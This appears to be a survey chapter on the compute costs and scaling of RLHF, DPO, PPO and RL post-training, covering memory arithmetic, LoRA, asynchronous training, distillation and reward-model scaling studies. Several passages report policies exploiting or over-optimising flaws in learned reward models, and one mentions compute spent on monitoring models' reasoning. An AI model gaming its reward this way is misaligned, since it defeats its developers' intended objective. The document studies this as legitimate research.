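The preference stage once took a small fraction of the compute used for pretraining. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues report 3,640 petaflop/s-days for pretraining GPT-3, 4.9 for SFT at the same size and 60 for PPO, which is 1.6% of the pretraining figure. (A petaflop/s-day is a thousand trillion operations per second for a day.) At the speed assumed in the worked example, PPO would take about 3,600 GPU-hours. This matches the operation count for a model 2.5 times as large as the one in the example only roughly, because InstructGPT's PPO run also included pretraining updates and used a much smaller reward model.

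Havrilla and colleagues' trlX benchmarks support the claim that cost rises in proportion to model size. With PPO, trlX processed 2.0 answers per second per GPU for a 1.3-billion-parameter model and 0.043 for a 66-billion-parameter one. The larger model had 51 times as many parameters and was 47 times slower. It would have been even slower if the researchers had not frozen half of its parameters.

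Meta's measurements follow a less regular pattern. Meta compared its asynchronous system, which generates answers and trains at the same time, with a synchronous one that alternates between the two. Every step used 2,048 answers to mathematics problems. The last two columns convert the step times into GPU-hours for 1.2 million answers, the number in the worked example.

| Model size | GPUs | Synchronous step | Asynchronous step | Synchronous GPU-hours | Asynchronous GPU-hours |
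|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 256 | 22.5 s | 8.9 s | 940 | 370 |
| 70B | 256 | 82.3 s | 20.7 s | 3,400 | 860 |
| 405B | 1,024 | 635.8 s | 59.5 s | 106,000 | 9,900 |

Cost rose less than proportionally with model size from 8 to 70 billion parameters, probably because the smallest model couldn't use 256 GPUs efficiently. From 70 to 405 billion, size rose 5.8-fold, but cost rose 31-fold in the synchronous system and 12-fold in the asynchronous one. The synchronous system had to split each copy of the largest model over 64 GPUs, compared with 8 for the 70-billion-parameter model, and GPUs that share a copy must constantly exchange intermediate results.

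These runs used automatic checks and had no critic, reward model or reference model, so the operation count is 8 per parameter instead of 20. At that count, the 70-billion-parameter run should have taken about 470 GPU-hours if the answers averaged 1,000 tokens. The asynchronous system took nearly twice that, and the synchronous system about seven times that. Solutions to these problems are often shorter than 1,000 tokens, which would make both systems less efficient than these ratios suggest.

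*Tulu 3* (2024) reports the GPU time for complete runs using PPO with automatic checks: 520 GPU-hours at 8 billion parameters, 2,880 at 70 billion and about 11,800 at 405 billion. The settings differed between sizes, so these figures don't isolate the effect of model size. The 70-billion-parameter run used 400,000 answers of at most 2,048 tokens. With one update per answer, the operation count gives at most about 720 GPU-hours. The actual run used four times as many, though extra updates from the same answers could account for much of the difference.

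A team budgeting for reinforcement learning should therefore multiply the operation count by at least two, and by five or more if its software is not well optimised.

### What grows with model size, and what is a choice

If a developer keeps the method, the data and the answers the same, these costs rise with the size of the model:

- **Memory** rises in proportion to the number of parameters, at 18 bytes each for DPO and 36 for PPO with four equal models.
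- **Operations per token** also rise in proportion. In a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, operations depend on the parameters it uses but memory depends on all of them.
- **Communication** rises because GPUs that train on different examples have to combine their gradients. Using a formula in *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026), each GPU sends and receives 245 GB per update for a 70-billion-parameter model on 8 GPUs, and 276 GB on 64. The traffic per GPU depends almost entirely on model size. Splitting one copy of a model between servers adds more traffic over slower connections.
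- **Each tuning run** rises in price for all these reasons, so the same search over β and the learning rate costs about ten times as much at 70 billion parameters as at 7 billion.

Longer answers, more answers per prompt and more prompts can increase the compute needed just as much, but developers choose these settings. In the PPO example, generating sixteen 4,000-token answers per prompt instead of four 1,000-token answers would take sixteen times as much compute, or about 18,700 GPU-hours, with the same 70-billion-parameter model.

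The right length for an attempt depends mostly on the task. Lambert reproduces Microsoft AI's figures for a million attempts in one day of a production run. The median attempt took 2 minutes for instruction-following, 7 minutes for mathematics and science, and 93 minutes for software engineering, with 249 turns. Larger models can take on longer tasks, so the costs of model size and attempt length often rise together, but a developer who trains a larger model only to improve its chat answers doesn't have to pay for 93-minute attempts.

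### Removing work from DPO

If a developer computes and stores the reference model's scores before DPO starts, that model doesn't have to stay in memory during training. This saves 2 of the 18 bytes per parameter, or a ninth of the total. At 70 billion parameters the saving is about 140 GB, which matches the figure in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). The guide also says that available memory doubles, but the space left for activations could double only if the GPUs were nearly full beforehand.

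Storing the reference model's scores reduces the total operations when a developer trains several times on the same data. In a search over nine settings, the reference model would run once instead of nine times, which saves about 22% of the operations. Storing the scores doesn't reduce the operations in a single pass over the data, because the reference model still has to process every answer once.

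Storing the reference scores in advance has almost no effect on quality. Tülu 3 did this and also processed the chosen and rejected answers separately instead of together, which reduces memory use further, and training losses were nearly identical. But the reference model is then fixed for the whole run. A developer who replaces it between rounds of iterative DPO has to score the data again each time, and online DPO can't use stored scores because the answers don't exist yet.

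*Stochastic Pruning of the DPO Computation Graph* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested other ways to save work. The one that saved the most memory did not change the objective. A language model normally calculates a score for every token in its vocabulary at every position, including the prompt and the padding that makes texts equal in length. DPO uses only the scores at positions in the answers. Skipping the rest cut peak memory from 23.6 to 14.7 GB per GPU for a 4-billion-parameter model.

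To save time, the researchers ran the backward pass for only one answer in each pair, chosen at random, and doubled its gradient. The forward pass still covered both answers, so the margin was exact. Averaged over many pairs, the gradient is the same as in ordinary DPO, but each update is noisier. By the operation count, this should save a quarter of the work, since half of the backward pass disappears. The measured savings were somewhat larger:

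| Model | Ordinary DPO | One backward pass per pair | Change in average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, first seed | 188 minutes | 128 minutes | −0.25 points |
| Qwen3 4B, second seed | 187 minutes | 131 minutes | −0.45 points |
| Mistral 7B | 211 minutes | 142 minutes | −0.31 points |

The accuracy losses were small but occurred in all three comparisons. Scores on open-ended tasks were slightly higher on average, though each comparison used only one pair of runs. The method seems useful for early experiments, where a team wants to rule out poor settings quickly, and less attractive for a final run that costs a few hundred dollars.

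Shortening the answers worked less well. When Wu and colleagues cut each answer at a random point in its second half, the number of tokens fell by 11%, but the time per step fell by only about 2%.

### Training a small set of added weights

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes the original parameters and trains a small correction to them. For a matrix of 8,192 by 8,192 parameters, the correction is the product of an 8,192 by 16 matrix and a 16 by 8,192 matrix. Together these contain 262,144 parameters, 0.4% of the original 67 million. Only the added parameters need gradients, 32-bit copies and Adam's averages. For DPO, the frozen original can also serve as the reference model when the correction is switched off.

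If LoRA added parameters equal to 1% of a 70-billion-parameter model, DPO would need about 151 GB of memory before activations, instead of 1,260 GB. Measured savings are smaller because training with LoRA still stores most of the activations. Havrilla and colleagues report that LoRA cut memory use to a third for a 6.9-billion-parameter model while training only 0.03% of the parameters. The LoRA-trained model reached the maximum reward on a simple task that rewarded positive sentiment.

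LoRA reduces memory use by a larger proportion than computation. The forward pass still runs the whole model, and the backward pass still goes through the frozen layers to reach the added weights in earlier ones. LoRA only avoids calculating gradients for the frozen parameters, which reduces a training pass from about 6 operations per parameter to 4.

In the trlX benchmarks, LoRA nevertheless saved far more time than this. The experiments used ILQL, an offline reinforcement learning method, on Anthropic's helpfulness data:

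| Model | Training | GPUs | Minutes to highest reward | Highest reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 6.9B | All parameters | 16 | 286 | −1.77 |
| Pythia 6.9B | LoRA | 16 | 58 | −1.68 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | All parameters | 32 | 156 | −1.88 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | LoRA, last 8 layers | 16 | 28 | −1.89 |

The LoRA runs also used a different learning rate, so they may have reached their best reward in fewer steps. The 20-billion-parameter run trained only the last eight layers. The table therefore shows that LoRA can be much faster in practice, but not that it makes each step five times faster.

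Full training did better than LoRA in *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models*. After DPO, accuracy at detecting paraphrases was 90.05% with full training and 88.48% with LoRA, a larger gap than between SFT and DPO. LoRA also saved no noticeable time, because the H100 already had enough memory for the model. But the model had only 124 million parameters, and the task was to choose between two labels. Neither study measures how much quality is lost by using LoRA for DPO or PPO on a large current model. LoRA makes most sense when full training won't fit on the available GPUs, or when a developer is searching over settings and will check the best one with full training.

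### Generating and training at the same time

In asynchronous training, one group of GPUs writes answers while another trains on answers it has already received. If every GPU were always fully used, this would take as long as using all the GPUs for one job and then the other, because each group has only part of the hardware.

*LlamaRL* shows that the gain comes largely from memory. In a synchronous system, every GPU has to hold the data for both training and generation, so the system must split each model over more GPUs and process fewer answers at a time. When separate groups of GPUs handle training and generation, each group holds only the data it needs and can divide the model in its own way. With asynchronous training, the GPUs also don't have to wait for the longest answer in every batch.

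At 405 billion parameters, separating the groups and splitting each copy of the model over 32 GPUs instead of 64 cut the time per step from 636 to 241 seconds. Splitting each copy over 16 GPUs and generating more answers at once cut it to 101 seconds. Using 8-bit numbers for generation, which let each copy fit on 8 GPUs, cut it to 60 seconds. Most of the 10.7-fold speed-up therefore came from dividing the model differently, and a well-designed synchronous system might achieve some of it.

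Asynchronous training saves less on small models. *MOLT* (2026) reports that 12,000 updates to a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 16 GPUs took 69 hours with asynchronous training and 165 hours without it.

The drawback of asynchronous training is that the policy learns from answers that a slightly older version of itself wrote. Meta's researchers correct for this by weighting each token by ρ, the probability ratio from PPO's objective. They cap the weight at a value between 2 and 10 so that a few tokens can't dominate an update. Without the correction, training was sometimes unstable. The Tülu 3 team instead limited the delay by always training on the second most recent batch.

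With these precautions, old answers seem to do little harm. In *MOLT*, average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks halfway through the run was 48.8% with asynchronous training and 48.9% without it. Meta found similar accuracy for the two systems at 8 billion parameters but didn't compare quality at larger sizes, where the time savings were greatest. Lanchantin and colleagues' semi-online DPO results, described earlier, also suggest that answers many steps old can be just as useful. Nearly all this evidence comes from mathematics problems with automatically checked answers. A policy trained against a learned reward model may be more sensitive to old answers, since it can start exploiting an error in the reward model before the developer notices.

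### Learning from a model that has already been tuned

A developer who needs models of several sizes can use distillation, which means tuning one model (the teacher) and training the others (the students) to imitate it. The developer then needs to buy labels, train a reward model and search for reinforcement learning settings only for the teacher. In the simplest version, the teacher generates answers once, and the developer can reuse them to train every student with SFT, in every run.

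On-policy distillation, which developers also use to merge specialist models, can take more compute per token than PPO, because a large teacher has to score every answer the student writes. With a 7-billion-parameter student and a 70-billion-parameter teacher, each token takes 14 billion operations for the student to write, 140 billion for the teacher to score and 42 billion for the student to train on, a total of 196 billion. PPO with four 7-billion-parameter models takes 140 billion. Distillation can still take less compute overall, because a signal at every token may allow the student to learn from fewer answers.

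*Learning from Teacher Continuations at Student States* (2026) tests OLIVE, a form of distillation in which the student begins an answer and the teacher continues it. With a student and teacher of 4 billion parameters each, OLIVE took about as long as on-policy distillation. When the student kept writing new beginnings during training, OLIVE took 28% less total time than on-policy distillation and performed only slightly worse than the synchronous version, which alternates between writing and training. The timing comparison covered only forms of distillation, so it doesn't show how much time distillation saves over reinforcement learning.

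It is also possible to avoid training the large model at all. The developer tunes a small model, then uses the change in its probabilities to adjust the large model's output as it writes. For each possible next token, the adjusted probability is proportional to

P(large) × P(small, tuned) / P(small, untuned)

Suppose the large model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. Tuning changes the small model's probabilities for them from 0.5 each to 0.2 and 0.8, or by factors of 0.4 and 1.6. Multiplying the large model's probabilities by these factors gives 0.24 and 0.64, which become 0.27 and 0.73 when rescaled to sum to 1. The formula comes from the derivation of DPO, in which the optimal policy is proportional to the reference model multiplied by e^(r/β). It uses the small model's log-ratio as r/β. The match is exact only for the probabilities of whole answers, so adjusting one token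 at a time is an approximation. The two models must also share a vocabulary.

In the worked example, running DPO on a 7-billion-parameter model would take 23 GPU-hours, compared with 233 for the large model. But every token the large model then generates needs two extra forward passes through small models, which adds 20% to the operations and 28 GB to the memory. The extra operations would cancel the saving after about 11 million answers of 1,000 tokens. A widely used product would reach that number quickly, so the method suits experiments, models with few users and cases where the developer can't train the large model.

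The arithmetic does not measure the quality of the answers. The large model keeps its own knowledge, but the adjustment reflects only what the small model learned from the preferences. In Rafailov and colleagues' summarisation experiments, the smallest model over-optimised soonest, and this method would pass such errors on to the large model. A developer should compare the adjusted model with the untuned large model before relying on it, which requires an evaluation but no further training.

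## What larger models and more compute bring

A larger model takes more compute to tune, but it doesn't necessarily improve more. *Does RLHF Scale?* (Hou, Du and colleagues, 2024) tested models with 9, 32 and 200 billion parameters and found that larger policies gained less from RLHF and that extra compute soon stopped helping. Later studies found gains that continued much further as compute increased, but most of them used reinforcement learning on problems that a program can check, where the reward comes from the check rather than from human preferences.

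### Smaller gains for larger policies

Hou and colleagues, from Tsinghua University and the Chinese company Zhipu AI, trained each reward model on chat, mathematics and code together, using preference pairs for chat and right-or-wrong labels for reasoning tasks. With a 32-billion-parameter reward model, RLHF raised the 9-billion-parameter policy's average score on three reasoning benchmarks, MATH, GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and LiveCodeBench (programming problems), by 4.4 percentage points. It raised the 200-billion-parameter policy's average by only 1.9 points.

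Gains may shrink as the policy grows because a 32-billion-parameter reward model is too weak to detect the mistakes of a policy six times its size. However, Hou and colleagues report that gains still shrank with a 200-billion-parameter reward model, which weakens this explanation without ruling it out. A fairer test would enlarge the policy and the reward model together, since a developer who can train a 200-billion-parameter policy can usually afford a reward model of the same size.

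Larger policies also start with higher scores, which leaves less room to improve. Before RLHF, the smallest policy averaged about 32% on the three benchmarks, so its gain of 4.4 points removed about 6.5% of its errors. The largest policy gained 1.9 points, which would be the same proportion if it had started at about 71%. That seems too high for these benchmarks in 2024, so the higher start probably explains only part of the difference in gains. However, the problems that a stronger model still gets wrong tend to be harder.

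The training settings could also matter. Hou and colleagues used the same training strategy for all model sizes, but Mahadik and colleagues' DPO results suggest that settings that suit a small model can work poorly for a large one.

Gao and colleagues compared two smaller policies and also found that the larger of the two gained less from RLHF. It is therefore reasonable to expect RLHF to improve larger models less, though they can still end up better than smaller ones.

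### More answers or a larger reward model

Hou and colleagues also kept the policy at 9 billion parameters and varied the rest of the process. The table gives average scores on the three benchmarks above plus GSM8K and MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

| Answers per prompt | Reward model | PPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RLHF | none | 50.7 | 50.7 |
| 4 | 9B | 52.3 | 52.0 |
| 4 | 32B | 53.5 | 53.6 |
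| 16 | 9B | 53.0 | 53.1 |
| 16 | 32B | 53.6 | 53.9 |

The larger reward model with 4 answers per prompt worked better than the smaller one with 16, and it needs much less compute. By the operation count in the previous section, the larger reward model adds about 26% to the compute PPO requires if the critic is as large as the policy, whereas going from 4 answers to 16 quadruples it. Hou and colleagues recommend 4 or 8 answers per prompt for most tasks.

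Training for longer helped little. The reward rose steadily during PPO training on a set of more than 200,000 prompts, but scores on MATH and LiveCodeBench rose quickly at first and then barely changed.

The benefit of a larger reward model did not extend to chat. On AlignBench, a Chinese benchmark of answer quality, policies trained with the smaller reward model did clearly better, and scores fell when the number of answers per prompt rose to 16. Hou and colleagues suspect that the larger reward model overfitted the noise in human preferences. Larger reward models did help in Gao and colleagues' experiments, but those used labels from a simulated annotator with consistent preferences. Developers need reward models most for human preferences, but the evidence that larger ones help is better for tasks with right answers.

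### More prompts and labels for single steps

More data improved the reward model more reliably than more training improved the policy. Hou and colleagues started with 11,000 mathematics questions and varied the number of questions and the number of solutions to each. A dataset of 55,000 solutions, for example, could contain 5 solutions for each of 11,000 questions or 40 for each of 1,375. At any given dataset size, using more questions produced a better reward model, measured by how well it picked the best of several solutions. With 40 solutions per question, the reward model improved almost linearly as questions were added.

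This partly answers the question of how to divide a labelling budget, which Aouad and colleagues' law for the number of comparisons leaves open. A team should buy new prompts before more answers to old ones. The experiment covered only mathematics, but a reward model for chat has to handle an even wider range of prompts.

Hou and colleagues also tested *process supervision*, in which the reward model learns from a label on each step of a solution and not only on the final answer. Human step labels are expensive, so the team generated them automatically. A model completed the solution several times from each intermediate step, and the team based the step's label on the share of completions that reached the correct answer. If 7 of 8 completions succeed from one step but only 1 of 8 from the next, the second step probably contains a mistake.

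On mathematics, reward models trained with process supervision chose better solutions from groups of 64 than reward models trained only on final answers, at every model size tested. The advantage did not carry over to tasks without step labels. At 9 billion parameters, process supervision helped on programming and hurt on science questions, and at 32 billion it did the reverse. For this reason, the team never trained a policy with these reward models, so they did not test whether process supervision would prevent the early plateau.

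### Why five million new prompts didn't help

Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found a similar plateau and looked for its cause in the prompts. They collected 5 million new training prompts covering mathematics, code, creative writing and other tasks, but RLHF did not improve. When they examined the reward model's scores, they found that the policy exploited the reward model more often and more severely on prompts with higher scores.

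Pre-PPO selects the prompts with the lowest scores and adds them to the original set. A low score suggests that the policy can still learn from a prompt, whereas a high score may mean that the policy can improve it only by exploiting the reward model's mistakes. Scores for mathematics and creative writing have different ranges, so the method normalises them within each type of task before selecting prompts.

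Shen and colleagues also changed the source of the reward, using automatic checks for reasoning tasks and a reward model that writes out its judgement for other tasks. The automatic checks were the hardest for policies to exploit, followed by written judgements when the reward model was given a correct answer, and then by written judgements that relied on the best of several answers from the SFT model. Training on mathematics and code first also improved the overall result.

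These findings support Hou and colleagues' observation that adding prompts alone helps little, but suggest that the limit comes from the reward and the choice of prompts. The experiments covered two model sizes, too few to show whether the improvements persist as models grow.

### How gains grow when a program checks the answers

If errors in the reward model cause the plateau, gains should last longer when the reward is almost free of errors. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours studying how gains grow in this case. Most of their experiments trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with checkable answers. They tested it on 1,000 held-out problems from the same dataset and fitted this curve to the results:

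pass rate = start + (ceiling − start) / (1 + (H/C)^s)

Here C is the compute used so far, H is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and s sets how steeply the curve rises. Suppose a model's pass rate starts at 30% and has a ceiling of 60%, with H = 2,000 GPU-hours and s = 1. The pass rate is then 45% after 2,000 GPU-hours, 54% after 8,000, 58.2% after 32,000 and 59.5% after 128,000. Gains level off here too, with each fourfold increase in compute adding less than the one before.

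The ceiling depends on the training recipe. The software that generates answers and the software that trains on them calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token, which distorts the updates. Computing the last layer in 32-bit precision reduced this mismatch and raised the fitted ceiling from 52% to 61%. The loss function and batch size also changed the ceiling, while other choices, such as how to normalise advantages, mostly changed how quickly a run approached it. Some methods that were ahead at small budgets fell behind at large ones, so a short comparison can favour the wrong recipe.

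Khatri and colleagues combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL. They fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run, and it closely predicted the results over the next 50,000. For a larger mixture-of-experts model, a fit to the first 16,000 GPU-hours predicted the results up to 45,000. These forecasts are useful, but they cover a fairly short range, and the later part of such a curve is flatter and therefore easier to predict.

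The larger model could reach a higher score. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) reports that it overtook the 8-billion-parameter model with one-sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. This result compares final scores, whereas Hou and colleagues compared how much each policy improved, so the two findings don't conflict. A team that wants the best possible model may do better by training a larger one briefly than a smaller one for a long time, if it can afford to run the larger model afterwards.

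### How far forecasts can be trusted

In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) tested forecasts over a much wider range of compute. They trained small networks at Google DeepMind to play two video games, Starpilot and Craftax. They used small runs to fit formulas for the best batch size, learning rate and model size, then checked each formula at ten times the compute. They also used the formulas to set up a run with 100 times the compute.

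Average game score was hard to predict, because points don't rise smoothly as a player improves. Elo ratings based on comparisons of agents' scores on the same levels were much more predictable. They rose by about 241 points in Starpilot and 224 in Craftax for every tenfold increase in compute, so an agent trained with ten times the compute wins about 80% of comparisons in Starpilot and 78% in Craftax. The best model size grew roughly as compute to the power 0.44, so the best way to use ten times the compute was to train a model about 2.8 times as large on about 3.6 times as much experience.

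The result about ratings may be useful for preference fine-tuning, although the formulas don't apply to language models. The ratings come from a Bradley–Terry model fitted to pairwise results, and developers already compare chat policies in pairs. A rating can keep rising as long as there are stronger opponents to compare against, unlike a win rate against a fixed opponent, which can't exceed 100%. Zheng and colleagues don't expect every task to have a scaling law. In Craftax, the best model size sometimes fell as compute increased, although the overall trend was upwards.

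In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) derived two approximations for how a language model's performance grows with compute. One is an S-shaped curve like ScaleRL's, and the other is a straight line in the logarithm of compute. Each holds only over part of training. When the researchers used curves fitted to early results to forecast later ones, the accuracy varied with the training data and the subject of the test. A curve that predicts mathematics scores well may therefore be of little use for predicting performance in programming or chat.

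### How to divide a fixed budget

A developer with a fixed budget can generate more attempts at each problem, put more problems in each batch or make more updates. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, measured the budget as the total number of attempts:

C = problems per batch × attempts per problem × updates

With 32 problems per batch, about a million attempts could be divided into 8 attempts per problem over 4,096 updates, or 512 attempts per problem over 64 updates. Researchers used about 120,000 GPU-hours to compare such splits on three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, mostly on mathematics problems with right-or-wrong rewards.

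The best number of attempts per problem rose with the compute budget along an S-shaped curve, then levelled off. On problems that the main model already solved 30–60% of the time, it levelled off at 512, although the researchers tested up to 2,048. On problems that the model solved at most about 6% of the time, it levelled off at a lower number, because hundreds of attempts at a problem the model can't solve provide no training signal. With 500 training problems instead of 6,000, the limit fell to 256, and training with 512 attempts led to overfitting.

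Extra attempts helped partly because training on one problem can make the model worse at another. With few attempts per problem, the model improved on some problems but ended up unable to solve others. More attempts spread the improvement more evenly. On the easier set, varying the number of problems per batch changed the validation reward by 1.9%, compared with 9.2% for varying the number of attempts per problem.

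These numbers are far higher than the 4 to 8 answers per prompt that Hou and colleagues recommend, but the two results may be compatible. The *IsoCompute Playbook* also found that small numbers of attempts were best at low budgets. The type of reward may matter too, since extra answers give a policy more chances to find a reward model's errors. The learning rates also differed. Cheng, Xie and colleagues increased theirs with the square root of the batch size, so a batch four times as large had twice the learning rate, and this worked better than keeping it constant. Hou and colleagues report a constant learning rate, which may have limited the gains from their larger batches.

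Running a reward model also uses part of the compute budget. Wilhelm and Kao (2026), in *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, divided the operations in GRPO training among generating answers, updating the policy and calculating rewards. They used LoRA to train Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, generating two answers per problem. For the 3-billion-parameter model, the runs with the highest rewards used about 72% of the budget for updates when simple rules provided the reward, and about 44% when a 7-billion-parameter process reward model did.

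This doesn't mean that a policy needs less training when it has a process reward model. By the operation count in the previous section, adding a 7-billion-parameter reward model to this setup would by itself lower the share spent on updates from 67% to 38%. (A cheaper stand-in for the process reward model had a similar share, which this calculation doesn't explain.)

The extra compute for the process reward model brought little measurable benefit. Its best run answered 71.4% of test questions correctly, compared with 69.8–70.8% for the best runs with rule-based rewards. With 500 questions, each score has a standard error of about two points. Wilhelm and Kao don't recommend any fixed division of the compute budget, and settings chosen from small pilot runs did not improve rewards in their held-out tests. A team should include the reward model in its compute budget and test whether one that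 needs less compute works as well.

### New abilities or better use of old ones

Higher accuracy after training can mean that a model has learned to solve new problems, or only that it more reliably solves problems it could already solve occasionally. One way to tell the difference is to give the model many attempts at each problem. Suppose a model solves one problem 50% of the time and another 1% of the time, and training changes these rates to 90% and 0%. Average accuracy on a single attempt rises from 25.5% to 45%. But with 1,024 attempts at each problem, the original model would almost certainly solve both, while the trained one would solve only the first.

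Cheng, Huang and colleagues found this pattern in much of their testing, especially in mathematics. They trained Qwen3 14B and Gemma 3 12B on 48,000 mathematics problems using GRPO. Accuracy on a single attempt usually rose, but the trained models often solved fewer problems than the originals when both had 1,024 attempts. On BoxNet, a planning task that Qwen3 rarely solved before training, its accuracy rose in both cases, from 3.8% to 9.9% on a single attempt and from 34% to 51% with 1,024.

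The researchers also compared the strategies in Qwen3's solutions to 240 questions. The model used an average of 3.24 different strategies per question before training and 2.66 after. About 13% of the trained model's solutions used a strategy that did not appear in 16 attempts by the original model. Some of these strategies may be new, but 16 attempts are too few to show that the original model could never have used them.

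*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* explains these results with a simplified model in which the policy first chooses a strategy and then carries it out. Training makes the strategies that work on the training problems more likely on every task. This helps on a new task if those strategies work there, and hurts if the task needs one that has become rare. The effect also depends on the starting model, since the same mathematics data moved Qwen3 and Gemma 3 in opposite directions on many other tasks. Extra compute on one kind of problem therefore does not reliably improve a model in general, and a developer should keep testing the other skills users need.

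### Where the leading laboratories' compute goes

The largest developers have greatly increased their spending on post-training despite these diminishing returns. In the SemiAnalysis estimate mentioned at the start, post-training's share of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute rises from 5% to 55%. Lambert takes the chart from a news site's account, and the figures for the later quarters are projections.

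Spending on pretraining probably grew even as its share of the total fell from 67% to 7%, because total spending grew so quickly. Josh You of the research group Epoch AI reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's spending has tripled each year. If the two companies' combined spending also tripled each year, it grew about 20-fold between early 2024 and late 2026. Pretraining spending would then have roughly doubled, while spending on post-training and reinforcement learning would have grown more than 200-fold.

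Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that OpenAI's compute in 2025 was split about equally between research and development (including training) and serving users. This is broadly consistent with SemiAnalysis's two training categories, which add up to 62% for both companies in late 2026, although the estimates cover different companies and dates.

Most of the growth in post-training seems to come from long tasks rather than preferences. In the Microsoft AI production run described earlier, instruction-following attempts were among the shortest and software engineering attempts were the longest. In between, the median attempt took 12 minutes for tool use, 34 for competitive programming, 51 for web research and 58 for web development. Some of this time is spent waiting for tools, so minutes are only a rough guide to compute. Long attempts also use more memory.

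Of the other costs Lambert lists, the closest to preference training is using language models to grade tasks that have no automatic check. These graders replace reward models trained on human comparisons, so preference training accounts for part of this cost. Monitoring is a newer expense. After a security incident in July 2026, OpenAI estimated that monitoring its models' reasoning added about 20% to the compute used by the monitored activity.

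The tasks have also become expensive. In *SemiAnalysis最新对谈*, a Chinese account of a discussion among SemiAnalysis analysts, 许 reports that a single high-quality software engineering task for reinforcement learning can cost more than $10,000. That would pay for about 10,000 human comparisons at $1 each. The analysts expected the major laboratories' data budgets to exceed $10 billion this year.

### What smaller groups can still do

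In *My recent talks on the state of post-training & open models* (2026), Lambert argues that complete post-training at the frontier is quickly moving out of reach of smaller groups, much as pretraining did by early 2023. He says post-training went from a fairly light process to the main source of progress in leading models in 18 months. He thinks the access problem can be solved, but only with a lot of funding and commitment.

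In October 2026 Marin, an open laboratory funded by a non-profit, released a mixture-of-experts model with 67 billion parameters, about 2 billion of them active for each token. *Post-Training in the Open* (Feuer, 2026) reports that post-training brought the model to about the level of OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models. That put it 9 to 15 months behind the best open-weight models of similar size. A small group can therefore still complete the process, but considerably later than the leading developers.

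Feuer attributes the difficulty partly to immature open software for reinforcement learning and partly to a lack of good public data. Other small laboratories buy private datasets and hire large engineering teams. Cheaper compute alone wouldn't remove either obstacle.

Preference fine-tuning is still affordable. In the earlier worked example, DPO on a 70-billion-parameter model cost about $470 in compute, excluding labels and the search for good settings. Research on how to scale reinforcement learning costs much more. At $2 per GPU-hour, the experiments in the *IsoCompute Playbook* would cost about $240,000 and those behind ScaleRL at least $800,000. Lambert lists scaling laws for reinforcement learning among the questions researchers have studied far too little. At these prices, few academic groups can study them at the sizes that matter to large developers.
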